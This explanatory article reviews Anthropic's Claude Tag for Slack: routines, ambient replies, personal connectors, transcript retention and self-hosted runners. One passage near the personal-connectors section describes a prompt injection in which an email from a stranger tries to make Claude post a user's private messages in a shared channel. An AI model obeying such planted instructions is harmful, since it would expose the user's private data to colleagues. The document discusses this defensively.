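Any member of a channel can create a routine there by describing it to Claude. In one example from Anthropic's *Set up routines*, someone asks Claude to read the channel's open threads every weekday at 9 a.m., check the tickets and pull requests linked in them, and post one line on each. Claude can also watch other channels for a topic and report once a day, or follow a pull request and tag someone if its automated tests fail.

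Each run works like a typed request, so a member can't use a routine to reach a tool that the channel doesn't have. The permission checker also reviews Claude's actions during routines. By December the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic warned Enterprise customers that if they turned this model off, the checker would block actions it normally allows. An administrator who turned it off could therefore break a scheduled job without changing the job itself.

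Schedules default to UTC, and Anthropic tells users to name their time zone because Claude may otherwise guess. A "9 a.m." report set in UTC would arrive in California at 1 or 2 a.m., depending on daylight saving time.

A routine can also cost money when it posts nothing. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude checks a monitoring dashboard every two hours and posts only if something has changed. Claude still starts a session for each check, or 360 sessions in a 30-day month. That would cost $72 a month at 20 cents a check, or $720 at the $2 per task assumed in the earlier cost example.

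Anyone in the channel can list, change or stop its routines, whoever created them. This helps when the creator is on holiday, but it also lets a member stop a report that a colleague relies on. According to Anthropic, by December members could see each routine's schedule, status and last run on the channel's settings page, and Owners could review routines in the console. Pluto Security found in July that nobody has to approve a new routine, so these lists are worth checking.

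Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* encourages teams to give Claude a responsibility. Instead of asking for a digest every Monday, a team can tell Claude that it is responsible for keeping the channel's open questions answered. Claude then checks the channel daily, answers what it can and tags the right person for the rest. This is harder to supervise than a digest because people notice when a digest doesn't arrive, but somebody has to read through the channel to find a question Claude overlooked.

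### Whether untagged replies were on at launch

Anthropic gave customers conflicting information about this. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that Claude would offer updates "if 'ambient' behavior is enabled", which suggests that someone had to turn it on. In its best-practice guide, Anthropic wrote that Claude responded only to tags by default, and that an administrator could turn on proactive replies in channels that didn't have them.

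Anthropic's June documentation already warned that Claude might answer a message in the main channel that didn't mention it. *Control when Claude Tag responds*, from July, called Claude "an ambient presence in the channel" and said that tagging Claude guaranteed a response but wasn't required for one. By December, the setting for this behavior was called "Respond automatically", and Anthropic confirmed that it was on by default.

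Some customers may have had different settings in the first weeks. But an administrator who read only the announcement would have expected Claude to stay quiet, and might not have learned otherwise until it joined a conversation.

### Why Claude missed work that nobody had asked for

Until August, a lightweight classifier decided whether Claude should act. This program sorted each new message into one of two categories, respond or don't respond, without using the messages around it.

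Anthropic illustrates the weakness with two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are dealing with the same bug. Priya has a theory about the cause and Devon has the evidence, but neither has a free hour to investigate and neither asks for help. Suppose Priya writes, "I wonder if the new connection limit is behind these timeouts", and Devon writes, "Every timeout today came from the two servers we updated last night."

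The classifier finds no question for Claude in Priya's message, so it returns "no." It returns "no" again for Devon's message. Both decisions are reasonable, but together the messages define a task, which is to find out whether last night's update changed the connection limit on those two servers.

Claude needed to see more of the conversation to catch Priya's remark. A classifier that triggered more readily could have caught it only by responding to passing theories in general, and engineers post many of those.

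### The four moves

In the new version, Claude makes the decision using messages from across the channel, its memory and any standing instructions. It then does one of four things:

- **Reply in the channel,** if the answer is short, Claude can verify it and the channel doesn't already know it.
- **Start work in a thread,** if the message deserves more time.
- **Pass the message to work already under way,** if it adds to something Claude is doing.
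- **Say nothing.**

In Anthropic's example, Claude starts a thread two minutes after the engineers' exchange, begins the investigation there and brings both engineers in. If Devon later posts another finding in the channel, Claude can pass it to that investigation. It can also connect two investigations that turn out to be about the same bug.

The access rules don't change. If the channel has no connection to the server logs, Claude can see that the two messages belong together but can't check the logs.

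Research by Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, supports this approach. They argue that an AI in a group conversation should do more than predict whose turn it is to speak. Their system privately forms possible contributions as the conversation goes on, and speaks when it has a strong enough reason to share one. It chose more appropriate moments to speak than the existing methods they compared it with. Claude's design differs in its details, but Claude too now considers what it could add before deciding whether to respond.

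### What "30% better" could mean

Anthropic says the change made Claude roughly 30% better at deciding whether to respond unprompted. It published no test set and no score for the old version, and it didn't say which kinds of mistake became rarer.

It did say that its rubric for grading Claude's choices includes how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. A person may be better suited even when Claude knows the answer. For example, if someone asks Devon why he designed a service in a particular way, Claude may find an explanation in an old thread, but Devon can say whether it still holds.

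The 30% is probably an improvement in scores on this rubric, although Anthropic doesn't say so. It also doesn't say whether people or another model did the grading, or how much weight each principle carried.

The figure probably doesn't mean that Claude made the right choice 30% more often. If the old classifier was right more than 77% of the time, a 30% increase would put the new version above 100%. A score that high is easy to reach, because most messages need no response. If 50 messages in 1,000 need one, a program that never responds is right 95% of the time.

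A 30% reduction in mistakes is possible, but it could describe very different products. Suppose that in 1,000 messages the old version interrupted needlessly 30 times and missed 20 chances to help. The new version then makes 35 mistakes instead of 50, and these are two of the ways it could get there:

| | Needless interruptions | Missed chances to help | Total mistakes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Old version | 30 | 20 | 50 |
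| New version, if it mainly became quieter | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| New version, if it mainly became more helpful | 30 | 5 | 35 |

A team annoyed by Claude would welcome the quieter version but find the other just as annoying. Missed chances are also harder to count than needless replies, because a grader has to work out what Claude could have contributed. With the engineers' bug, for example, nobody reading either message alone would have recorded a mistake.

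### How much interruption a useful reply is worth

Anthropic wrote in August that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." In its best-practice guide, though, it suggests that teams might want Claude to answer everything in a busy feedback channel, because people will correct a wrong answer but nobody corrects a missed question. A planning channel might need only a scheduled update.

Both positions can be right, since the time an interruption takes up depends on how many people read it. Suppose a reply takes each member 10 seconds to read and, when useful, saves one of them 20 minutes. In a channel of forty, reading it takes 400 seconds in total, so the team breaks even if one reply in three is useful. In a channel of five, reading it takes 50 seconds, and one useful reply in 24 is enough. The calculation leaves out broken concentration and the harm from wrong answers, both of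 which would increase the share of replies that must be useful.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) measured some of this trade-off. In the study, 18 people programmed with three versions of an AI assistant: one that waited for a request, one that offered help unprompted, and one that also showed its presence and what its help related to. People worked more efficiently with unprompted help, but it disrupted their work. The added signals reduced the disruption.

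The study supports having Claude investigate in a thread, where people can see what it is doing without filling the main conversation. It is weaker evidence about how often Claude should speak, because each participant was working on their own code and a suggestion interrupted only the person it was meant to help. In a Slack channel, most people who read a reply may have no use for it.

### When Claude stops following a channel

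If Claude keeps concluding that it has nothing to add, it "goes to sleep" in that channel until someone tags it. Anthropic had described much the same behaviour in July, so the August update did not introduce it.

This suits a channel where people mostly chat, but it is a problem in one that is quiet until something goes wrong. If Claude has gone to sleep in an outage channel, it may not react to the first report of an outage unless somebody tags it. A team that needs Claude to catch such reports should set up a routine rather than rely on ambient behaviour.

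Members can also quiet Claude themselves. The options differ in how much they cover:

| Action | Effect |
| :- | :- |
| Tell Claude in a thread to respond only when tagged | Quiets that thread |
| Press the thumbs-down button under a reply | Mutes that thread until someone tags Claude or sends "@Claude !unmute" |
| Turn off "Respond automatically" | Stops new untagged replies in the channel, but not in threads Claude has already joined |
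| Remove Claude from the channel | Stops it reading the channel directly or posting there |

Anthropic says the thumbs-down button mutes the thread, so someone who presses it just to rate a poor answer may mute the thread by accident. Claude posts a notice so colleagues can tell why it has gone quiet.

People can also give Claude more specific instructions, such as to join only conversations about releasing software. Claude has to interpret these instructions, so the setting is safer for channels where it should never speak uninvited. In August, Anthropic said any member could change the setting. By December, members needed an account in their company's Claude organisation to use the page where the setting appears, and an administrator could restrict editing there.

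Some channels are off limits by default, including those with guests or people from another company unless an administrator allows Claude there. Even then, an untagged message can prompt a new reply only if it comes from one of the company's own members, according to Anthropic. Claude can read the outsiders' messages as background. It also doesn't respond in channels shared between workspaces that belong to different Claude organisations, and Owners can block other channels by name.

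### Who pays for the extra reading

Anthropic said in August that the additional context would not count towards usage or spending limits on any plan, but it described the update as coming at no extra cost "today", which leaves room to charge later.

The company still pays for any work that Claude then starts. If Claude began five investigations each working day at $2 each, they would add $210 to the bill for a month with 21 working days. Better judgement could raise the bill, because Claude would find more work worth doing. The channel's spending limit caps the total, but the same limit applies to investigations Claude chose and ones a person urgently needs.

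### The sense of being watched

On launch day, Constantin described Claude Tag as an always-on AI that follows Slack conversations. The description fits the August version better. The old classifier also received every message, but it evaluated each message separately. Claude now connects what different people say, which is how it can help Priya and Devon.

The same ability may make people more careful about what they write. Priya mentioned a half-formed theory to colleagues, and within two minutes Claude had started investigating it. If the theory is wrong, everyone in the channel can read the result. Some engineers will be glad that someone checked, but others may stop thinking aloud in public channels, which would make Claude less useful because it depends on those remarks.

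Claude can still read the channel's history when someone tags it, even if automatic replies are off. Any member can remove Claude from the channel unless a Slack administrator has restricted the command for removing it, but by default Claude's keyword search still covers public channels after it is removed. A team that wants to keep a discussion from Claude therefore usually needs a private channel that Claude isn't in.

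## Personal connectors, data retention and the product by December 2026

On 24 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude could use a member's personal connectors, the tools linked to their own Claude account, for that member's requests in channels. Until then, most customers could use them only in direct messages. An early version of Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes a trial with a limited number of organisations. According to the blogger Sébastien's notes on Claude Tag, every Team organisation got the feature with the announcement, with no setup needed, and Enterprise organisations were to follow.

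In the announcement's example, an employee asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what her team has released. Claude reads the merged pull requests through the channel's GitHub connector and the plan through her own Drive connector. Before the change, Claude could not have read the plan, because only she could open it. Much of what people need at work is private in the same way. No administrator would connect one person's calendar or inbox to a channel of forty people.

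### A request for a free half-hour

Anthropic explains the steps using a calendar request as an example. Suppose Ana asks Claude in a channel to find her a free half-hour on Thursday afternoon. Claude replies in the thread with a prompt that only Ana can see, asking whether it may use her connectors. She can choose "Allow", "Allow with review" or "Don't allow".

If Ana chooses "Allow with review", Claude reads her calendar, shows her the slot it found and posts it only after she approves it. If she chooses "Allow", Claude checks the result for sensitive content, holds anything it flags until she has seen it and posts the rest directly, so a free slot at 2:30 would normally appear in the thread straight away. "Don't allow" refuses only this request, and Claude may ask again next time.

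Ana can also save her answer, which then applies in every channel. A saved answer is convenient but easy to forget. If she saves "Allow" while working in a private channel with three colleagues, Claude will later use her connectors without asking in a channel that the whole company reads. She can change the saved answer on the Home tab of the Claude app in Slack.

### What colleagues can do in the thread

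Ben can read whatever Claude posts for Ana, and he can make his own requests in the same thread. Those requests run with the channel's access. If he also wants to find a free half-hour, Claude can offer to use the calendar on his account, but it can't open Ana's calendar for him.

Claude is designed to treat Ben's messages about Ana's task as information. If he writes that the Thursday meeting has moved to Friday, Claude can take that into account, but if he tells it to post Ana's schedule for the whole week, it should ignore that instruction. This differs from ordinary channel work, where anyone can redirect a task.

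Colleagues also lose a way to check the answer, because only Ana can open the session where Claude does the detailed work, whereas others in the channel can open the record of an ordinary task. Only Ana gets the button to stop this task, and the calendar's log shows the work under her name.

Routines and work that Claude starts by itself never use personal connectors, because Anthropic requires the member to have made the request. This restriction also avoids two problems with routines. Nobody may be there to answer the prompt when a routine runs, and any member of a channel can change its routines, so a colleague could otherwise rewrite a job that reads Ana's email. Unattended work therefore still needs shared tools. Sébastien describes an on-call channel where Claude needs shared access to monitoring and deployment history to investigate failures at night.

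### What replaced the June guarantee

In June, Anthropic argued that a channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents." That argument depended on keeping personal credentials out, so it no longer holds. If Ana allows it, Claude can read her private documents and post what it finds where everyone in the channel can see it. Her privacy now depends on what she approves and on how well Claude's checks work.

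The strongest new safeguard is that other people's requests can't use Ana's connectors. The content check is weaker. It looks for material such as passwords, pay and personnel records, medical information, customer details and unannounced plans. Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't test whether others in the channel have the same access as Ana. Suppose a colleague has sent her blunt comments on a draft presentation, meant only for her. The comments fit none of the listed categories, so Claude could summarise them for forty people without the check stopping it.

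Email carries a further risk because a stranger could send Ana a prompt injection designed to make Claude post her other messages in the channel. Anthropic designs Claude to resist this, but "Allow with review" is safer because Ana would see the messages before anyone else did.

Even that option covers only what Claude posts. Anthropic doesn't describe it as a way to approve each change Claude makes in a connected tool. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector, for example, has been able to send email and edit files since July if the user's company allows it.

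On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require members to review every message that uses their connectors, which removes the "Allow" option. On the Team plan, each member decides. An Owner can also add topics to the check, such as board meeting notes. During the trial, Enterprise Owners set the review rule separately for each workspace or channel, and could choose "Share without review", which stopped members from reviewing results first. The December settings apply to the whole organisation and don't include "Share without review". This is better for members, but a company can no longer require review only in its riskier channels.

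The feature has no organisation-wide setting to turn it off. Anthropic tells administrators who want to keep a service out of channels to manage the connector itself, but doing so probably also affects people who use that connector privately in the Claude app.

Enterprise customers can block these tasks by turning off the Opus 5 model, though this seems to be a side effect rather than an intended control. Claude uses Opus 5 to check the tasks, whichever model the thread uses, and declines them if the organisation has turned it off. Few companies would give up a model for this purpose. An administrator is more likely to block the tasks by mistake, by removing Opus 5 after moving to Opus 5.5, which would stop everyone's calendar requests from working.

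A security team that approved Claude Tag because of the June argument should review it again, most urgently on the Team plan, where the feature turned on without any action by an administrator.

### Which of the June plans have shipped

Personal connectors partly fulfil Anthropic's June plan to let a user approve a single sensitive action. If a channel has read-only access to a database, a senior engineer with a suitable connector on her own Claude account can now let Claude use her access for her request, without giving anyone else in the channel that access. But her approval covers a whole task, and Claude can use her connectors as needed during it. If she saves her answer, the permission remains in place for later tasks. She also can't grant Claude's own service account permission for one extra action.

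Anthropic has not shipped the other feature it planned in June, an "identity-aware overlay" that would also check the requester's own permissions. Anthropic confirms that, as of December, if a channel's connector can open a document that Ana's account can't, Claude can still read and summarise it for her. The Cloud Security Alliance recommended checking the requester's permissions. It also suggested checking that everyone in the channel is allowed to see an answer before Claude posts it, which Claude doesn't do either.

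A company can get some of the effect of the overlay by attaching few shared tools and having people use their own connectors for the rest. In the tools people connect themselves, Claude can reach only what the person asking can reach. The company gives up routines that need those tools, and every member needs a Claude account with the connectors set up.

### What Anthropic keeps

Slack and Anthropic each keep a record of Claude's work in Slack. The messages and files in Slack follow the company's Slack retention settings. Anthropic keeps a separate transcript of each session, which contains the messages Claude received (including those from guests) and who sent them, attached files, whatever Claude retrieved from Slack and connected tools, and everything it wrote or did. Anthropic also stores Claude's notes, its routines and their run history, administrators' settings, and the links between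 members' Slack and Claude accounts.

These transcripts have no default retention period, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Restarting a session only archives the old transcript.

Suppose Maya pastes a customer's passport number into a thread where Claude is working, then deletes the message. The number disappears from Slack but stays in Claude's transcript of the thread. If she edits the message instead, the transcript keeps both versions. Her company can't delete a single thread's transcript through Slack or Claude's settings. It can delete everything Claude holds for the channel, wait for a retention period to expire if it has set one, or ask Anthropic to remove the data. Enterprise customers can read the transcript through the Compliance API but can't use the API to delete it.

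Anthropic set out in August what various actions delete from its side:

| Action | What it deletes | Whether Claude still responds |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Archive a channel in Slack | Nothing | Not while the channel is archived |
| Delete a channel in Slack | The channel's transcripts, notes, routines and published pages | The channel is gone |
| Remove a channel's scope in Claude's settings | The same data, including threads in progress | Yes, starting afresh |
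| Disconnect a workspace | All its transcripts, including direct messages, with its notes, channel routines and settings | Not in channels |
| Turn Claude Tag off | Nothing | No |
| Remove a member from the Claude organisation | Nothing | Not to that member |

Disconnecting a workspace leaves the access bundles in place, because they belong to the whole organisation. Uninstalling the Slack app from one workspace also deletes that workspace's data. On Enterprise Grid, though, removing an organisation-wide installation deletes no data, so a large company that uninstalls the app when it stops using Claude Tag could wrongly assume that its transcripts were deleted.

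Employees have little control over their own records. On Team and Enterprise plans, deleting a Claude account does not delete the person's direct messages with Claude or the notes Claude made from them.

### Automatic deletion on the Enterprise plan

In late August, Anthropic offered no automatic deletion for Claude Tag. It has since added a setting for Enterprise customers that lets an Owner have sessions deleted after 30 to 36,500 days (about 100 years) without activity. Anthropic says deletion can take up to 30 more days, so with the shortest setting a transcript may last about 60 days after the last activity, and backup copies somewhat longer.

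Activity includes any message, edit or reaction that reaches Claude. Under a 30-day rule, a thread's transcript could therefore be kept indefinitely if somebody adds such a reaction every few weeks.

The setting does not affect Claude's notes, routines or published pages. If Claude had saved the customer's passport number in a note, the company would also have to find and delete that note.

An Owner can't exempt a channel or a person from automatic deletion. If the company's lawyers need to preserve one channel's transcripts for a lawsuit, someone has to copy them before they're deleted or turn off automatic deletion for everyone. Anthropic can't recover deleted sessions, doesn't notify the people who used them and doesn't record these deletions in the audit log. Members may also have to allow their personal connectors again after a deletion.

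Claude Tag doesn't work under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic doesn't store customer data after returning a response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. If a company switches to zero data retention after connecting Slack, Claude stops responding, but the data already stored remains. An Owner has to disconnect each workspace to delete it.

### Running sessions on the company's own machines

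Companies that want Claude's code and files on their own computers can use a self-hosted environment. Machines inside the company's network run a program called a runner, which takes sessions from Anthropic's queue and executes them. This lets Claude use internal databases and software that the company doesn't expose to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, the option is in public beta on the Team and Enterprise plans and is off by default.

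Prompts, replies and tool results still go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript even if the customer runs the model through Amazon or Google. Anthropic's retention setting doesn't delete files that a session left on a runner, so the customer has to delete those itself.

The bigger drawback for Claude Tag is that Claude can't yet use access bundles in these sessions. A support team that connects Claude to its ticket system through a bundle would lose that connection if it moved sessions to its own machines. For now, the option suits coding work that needs internal systems. Anthropic says most teams are better served by Anthropic's infrastructure.

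Self-hosting also exposes those machines to more people. If an Owner sends Claude Tag's channel sessions there, anyone in the Slack workspace can start one by default, even without a Claude account. Anthropic advises assuming that all of those people can run code on each machine, and keeping only data and credentials there that all of them may read. One runner can also serve sessions started by different people, because it attributes them all to the same Claude Tag agent.

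### Group direct messages

A few people can work with Claude in a group direct message without creating a channel, for example to draft a checklist for a pricing page change. Claude has only workspace-wide access there, so it can't use tools attached only to a private channel, even if everyone in the conversation belongs to that channel.

In group messages, personal connectors work as they do in channels. Claude uses them only for requests from the person who owns them, and asks permission first. In a one-to-one direct message, it can use them without asking. The organisation pays for work in a group message, and the same restrictions on who may use Claude apply.

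### Plans and models in December

In early December 2026, more than five months after its launch, Claude Tag was still in public beta and limited to Slack and the Team and Enterprise plans. Customers had good reason to take seriously Anthropic's warning that features may change, because the rules on connectors and retention had changed considerably since August.

Anthropic decides which models Claude Tag offers, and each company can narrow the list. The choices include Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic released new versions of both in September. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. In a thread, members can ask Claude which models they can use there and have it switch. For direct messages, they can pick a model on the app's Home tab if their organisation has turned on model selection, but this affects only new conversations.
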